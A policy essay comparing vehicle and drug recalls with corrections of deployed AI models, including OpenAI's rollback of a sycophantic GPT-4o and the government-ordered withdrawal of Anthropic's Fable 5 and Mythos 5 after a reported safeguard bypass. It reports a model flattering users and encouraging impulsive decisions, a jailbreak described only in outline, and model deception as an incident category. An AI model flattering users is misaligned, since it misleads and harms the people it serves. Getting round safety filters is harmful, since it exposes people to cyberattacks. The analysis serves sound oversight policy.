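On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. The update may still have had an effect, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential, so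 outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, the later improvements may have done what the November update alone did not, although violations can occur without a citation.

Waymo handled a later fault more cautiously. It filed a recall in July 2026 over cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after 11 cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. It had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026). Keeping the cars off freeways is a use-case limit in the IAPS report's terms, and Austin had asked for the same kind of limit around schools a year earlier.

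### Proving that a software fix works

Remote updates nearly solve the problem of reaching every vehicle, but a completion rate of 100 percent means only that every car has the new software, not that the update fixed the defect. Remote updates can also make it harder to prove that a fix worked, because a company may send the next update before anyone has measured the effect of the last one.

The developer of a hosted model could reach its users just as quickly, except for any business customers allowed to stay on an older version. Those customers would be in the same position as Tesla drivers who never switched on the new setting. A remedy for a serious danger would therefore have to apply to everyone by default, with no way to turn it off.

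In one respect, a remedy should be easier to test on a model than on a car, because a developer can give the same thousand prompts to the old and new versions and compare the answers. Waymo cannot repeat the same morning in Austin with real children. But this comparison covers only prompts that somebody has thought of, and people who want dangerous answers will look for new ones. The test also has to cover the whole service, including any filters and human reviewers, since the January incident depended on a person's mistake.

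The Waymo cases suggest that an AI developer should first block the dangerous use, then install the fix, and lift the block only when evidence shows that the behaviour has stopped. The developer would have to choose how to measure the behaviour, and the threshold for lifting the block, before seeing the results. It would also keep the faulty version available to outside testers and tell them about any later change to the fix, so that they could check its comparison of the faulty and fixed versions.

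### Where a chatbot differs from a car

A car has a defined task, and traffic law sets out much of how to do it properly, so it was clear that a Waymo car should not pass a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo could also compare its cars with human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on a recall. For a general-purpose chatbot, a regulator would have to decide what counts as a failure in each of its many uses, and how many failures amount to a defect.

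Bystanders can also see a car go wrong. The Waymo investigation started with a news report, and Austin's school buses carried cameras that recorded passing vehicles. Chatbot conversations are private, and often only the developer's employees can examine them in bulk. An AI regulator would therefore depend on the developer for evidence even more than NHTSA depends on manufacturers.

Harm is difficult to count even with cars, and it would be harder to count with chatbots. Tesla receives automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. The death count in the GM recall rose from 13 to 124 even though investigators had wrecked cars to examine. With a chatbot, the harm may come weeks after the conversation, when a user acts on bad advice or uses a dangerous recipe. Investigators would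 have to establish that the user relied on the model's answer and would not have found the same information elsewhere.

AI models have no good equivalent of mileage. NHTSA can compare crashes per mile before and after an update. An AI developer can count conversations, but counting a million requests for recipes doesn't help it estimate the danger of ten requests for help with a virus.

Every car also has a vehicle identification number. NHTSA used these numbers to ask Tesla which software version each car had, when Tesla sent the remedy, and when the car installed it. A hosted model needs such a number for investigating problems rather than for repairing them. Someone who has only a screenshot of a harmful answer may be unable to tell which version of the model produced it, or what instructions another company's app had added. Developers could solve part of this by attaching a version number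 to every answer and recording the settings used to produce it. This would not work for copies of open-weight models, and nobody could calculate a completion rate for them because nobody knows how many exist.

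## What happens when a deployed AI model is corrected

AI developers have already corrected models used by hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models after a government order, though no recall law governed this case or OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered its users, a fault known as sycophancy. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

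The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Waymo's school bus fault also came from an interaction that separate tests might have missed.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because users who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

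By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began rolling the model back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had been in use for about five days. Under the Safety Act, a car company that recognised a defect on a Sunday would have until Friday to report it.

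OpenAI made the decision alone and had published no threshold for pulling an update. It described the restored version as more balanced, but neither this account nor OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports how sycophantic the model was before and after the rollback. Outsiders therefore had little more evidence for judging the rollback than they had for judging Tesla's disputed fix. OpenAI had also released five major updates in under a year without changing the name GPT-4o, and it did not announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user who noticed the change could not identify the version by its name, just as GM's investigators could not distinguish different switches by their shared part number.

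OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over a model's bad behaviour even when its test scores look good. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic claimed that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

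Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) gives two accounts of what followed. A senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

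At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using either model unless the company obtained a licence. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it removed both models for everyone that day.

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, and said the law did not require one.

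The government had reason to move quickly, since Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that other public models could already do what the reported method exposed, and that recalling models over such narrow findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

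The two models returned on different terms.

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Return began | 26 June | 1 July |
| Who regained access | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | Users worldwide |
| Main safeguard | A government-approved list, which Lutnick could change at any time | A new filter against the reported method |
| Next step | Anthropic and the government discuss adding other organisations | Anthropic refines the filter to block fewer harmless requests |

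The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could identify its users. Alosetron similarly returned to a small group with a strong need for it. Fable 5 had to wait for a technical repair. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter stops the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so in effect Anthropic rolls back the model for that request only.

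Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

But nobody had published what the repair had to achieve. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted after the first letter of relief that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Anthropic later reported that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell what standard the old ones had failed.

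The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected mainly that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it thinks a process set up by Congress would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

The objection is sound, though it does not show that the decision was wrong. The government had good reason to keep the reported method secret, but it could have published the level of danger that justifies a withdrawal. It was no more open about its wider plans. In early August, the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for testing new models (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026), but the framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

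### Export controls compared with a recall law

An export control restricts who can receive a product, whereas a recall deals with a product that is unsafe no matter who uses it. Lutnick's order left Americans free to use both models, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to Americans, including criminals. Export controls would also have done little about GPT-4o's flattery, which harmed Americans as much as anyone else.

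It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June.

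The procedures also differ. NHTSA must publish an initial decision and hear the manufacturer's arguments before it orders a recall. Lutnick used a private notice called an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly. The FDA can also stop distribution of a controlled substance immediately, but Congress has defined what danger the agency must find first and what steps must follow.

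Those limits matter most when a government and a company are already in conflict. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers therefore suspected that the June order was retaliation. A published standard would have let them check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

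### The law in December 2026

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and may accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

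The Act allows these requests where they are "necessary and appropriate", which is an imprecise standard, but a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The power covers dangers to Europeans as well as dangers from abroad. The Act distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops further supply of an AI system, from a recall, which disables systems that customers already have. The distinction matters little for a hosted model, because cutting off access does both.

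Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers (2025) sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, so Blumenthal's 2023 complaint that AI companies had nowhere to report an alarming failure is partly out of date. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act (2025) sets a 72-hour deadline, starting in January 2027.

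Most of these duties begin only after serious harm. California's definition also includes one warning sign, a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. But it probably would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery or the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The federal rule for consumer products requires companies to report much earlier, once they have evidence of a dangerous defect.

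Congress has not given any federal agency the power to recall AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might still not know in advance what would get its model blocked.
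- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released. That would give the regulator the kind of leverage that the FDA has over drug companies.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see evidence that outsiders cannot. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Copies that nobody can call back

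Even a well-designed recall law would have little effect on open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers cannot recall these models after release, and that users can retrain them to get past their safeguards. Drug recalls are incomplete too, since the FDA closes them while some tablets are still in people's homes. Unlike model weights, though, those tablets eventually expire and cannot be copied.

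Most people cannot run a very large model on their own computers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that government controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are an obvious candidate, because those that offer ready-to-run models can stop offering one. The websites that distribute weights can also delete the files.

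Customers who rent bare machines and load their own software are harder to stop from running a recalled model. A cloud company could check for files that match the model, but even slight retraining changes the files, and many customers would object to the inspection. Foreign hosts could ignore an American order, and smaller models don't need a host. Refusing to host a model might therefore end its use in mainstream businesses but leave it available to determined attackers, whom a safety recall most needs to stop.

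For open-weight models, testing before release has to provide much of the protection that recalls provide for other products. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning these models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

### Users who depend on a model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, including some who thought of GPT-4o as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

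The pressure to bring back GPT-4o was of a kind that O'Brien and colleagues did not discuss. They expected resistance from businesses whose products would break, but here it came from individuals who were attached to the model's personality. A flattering model may be particularly hard to withdraw, because the people it harms may be the ones who most want to keep it. However, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so the episode does not show that a company would give in over a serious danger.

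When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, allied governments were already using it to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The withdrawal was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took away a tool these governments were using to defend against them.

Developers can reduce the disruption by preparing fallbacks and restricting only the dangerous use. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June withdrawal of Fable 5, and a new filter later allowed the company to restore Fable 5 with the dangerous use blocked. When a fault is less serious, developers can give users notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users about two weeks' notice.

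A fallback is less useful to someone who wants a particular model as a companion, or to a security team that needs the most capable one. An allowlist like the one Lutnick approved for Mythos 5 would serve the security team better. That list took two weeks to arrange in June, but a developer could agree on one with the government before release.

### Harm already done and rivals with the same flaw

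Withdrawing a model will not retrieve instructions for making a pathogen that it has already given someone. But the developer of a hosted model can look for the people involved, which a drug company often cannot do. Anthropic required that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This data could help Anthropic find the accounts that had used a newly reported method, and it could then alert the authorities.

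Some people may have left a job or stopped a treatment because the April version of OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged them, and they would not learn from a rollback that the advice was faulty. Neither of OpenAI's post-mortems mentions contacting individual users. In a drug recall, by contrast, the company has to consider whether patients would notice the fault themselves.

Users may also switch to a rival model with the same flaw. Anthropic tested several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could produce the results that had caused concern about Fable 5. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore left any danger from those results in place elsewhere, and if the results were harmless, they were a weak reason to withdraw it. The government could answer that the same method might have exposed abilities of Fable 5 that no one had yet found,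 but it published no evidence of this.

Industry-wide notice would help with shared flaws. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The proposal has four criteria:

- How far the method takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- How many kinds of attack it helps with
- How little work it takes to turn the method into a real attack
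- How easily other people could find it

This is the closest thing AI developers have to the FDA's health hazard evaluation. The first criterion takes rival models into account, so if five companies' models share a dangerous flaw, each could get a low score because it adds little to what the other four can do, and no company would act.

In the valsartan recalls, the discovery of NDMA in one manufacturer's ingredient led to tests on other products and further recalls. An AI regulator could likewise confidentially tell every major developer about a reported flaw, require each one to test for it within a few days, and then judge the models together. It would have to delay any public warning until the developers had repaired their models, because explaining the flaw earlier would teach people how to exploit it.
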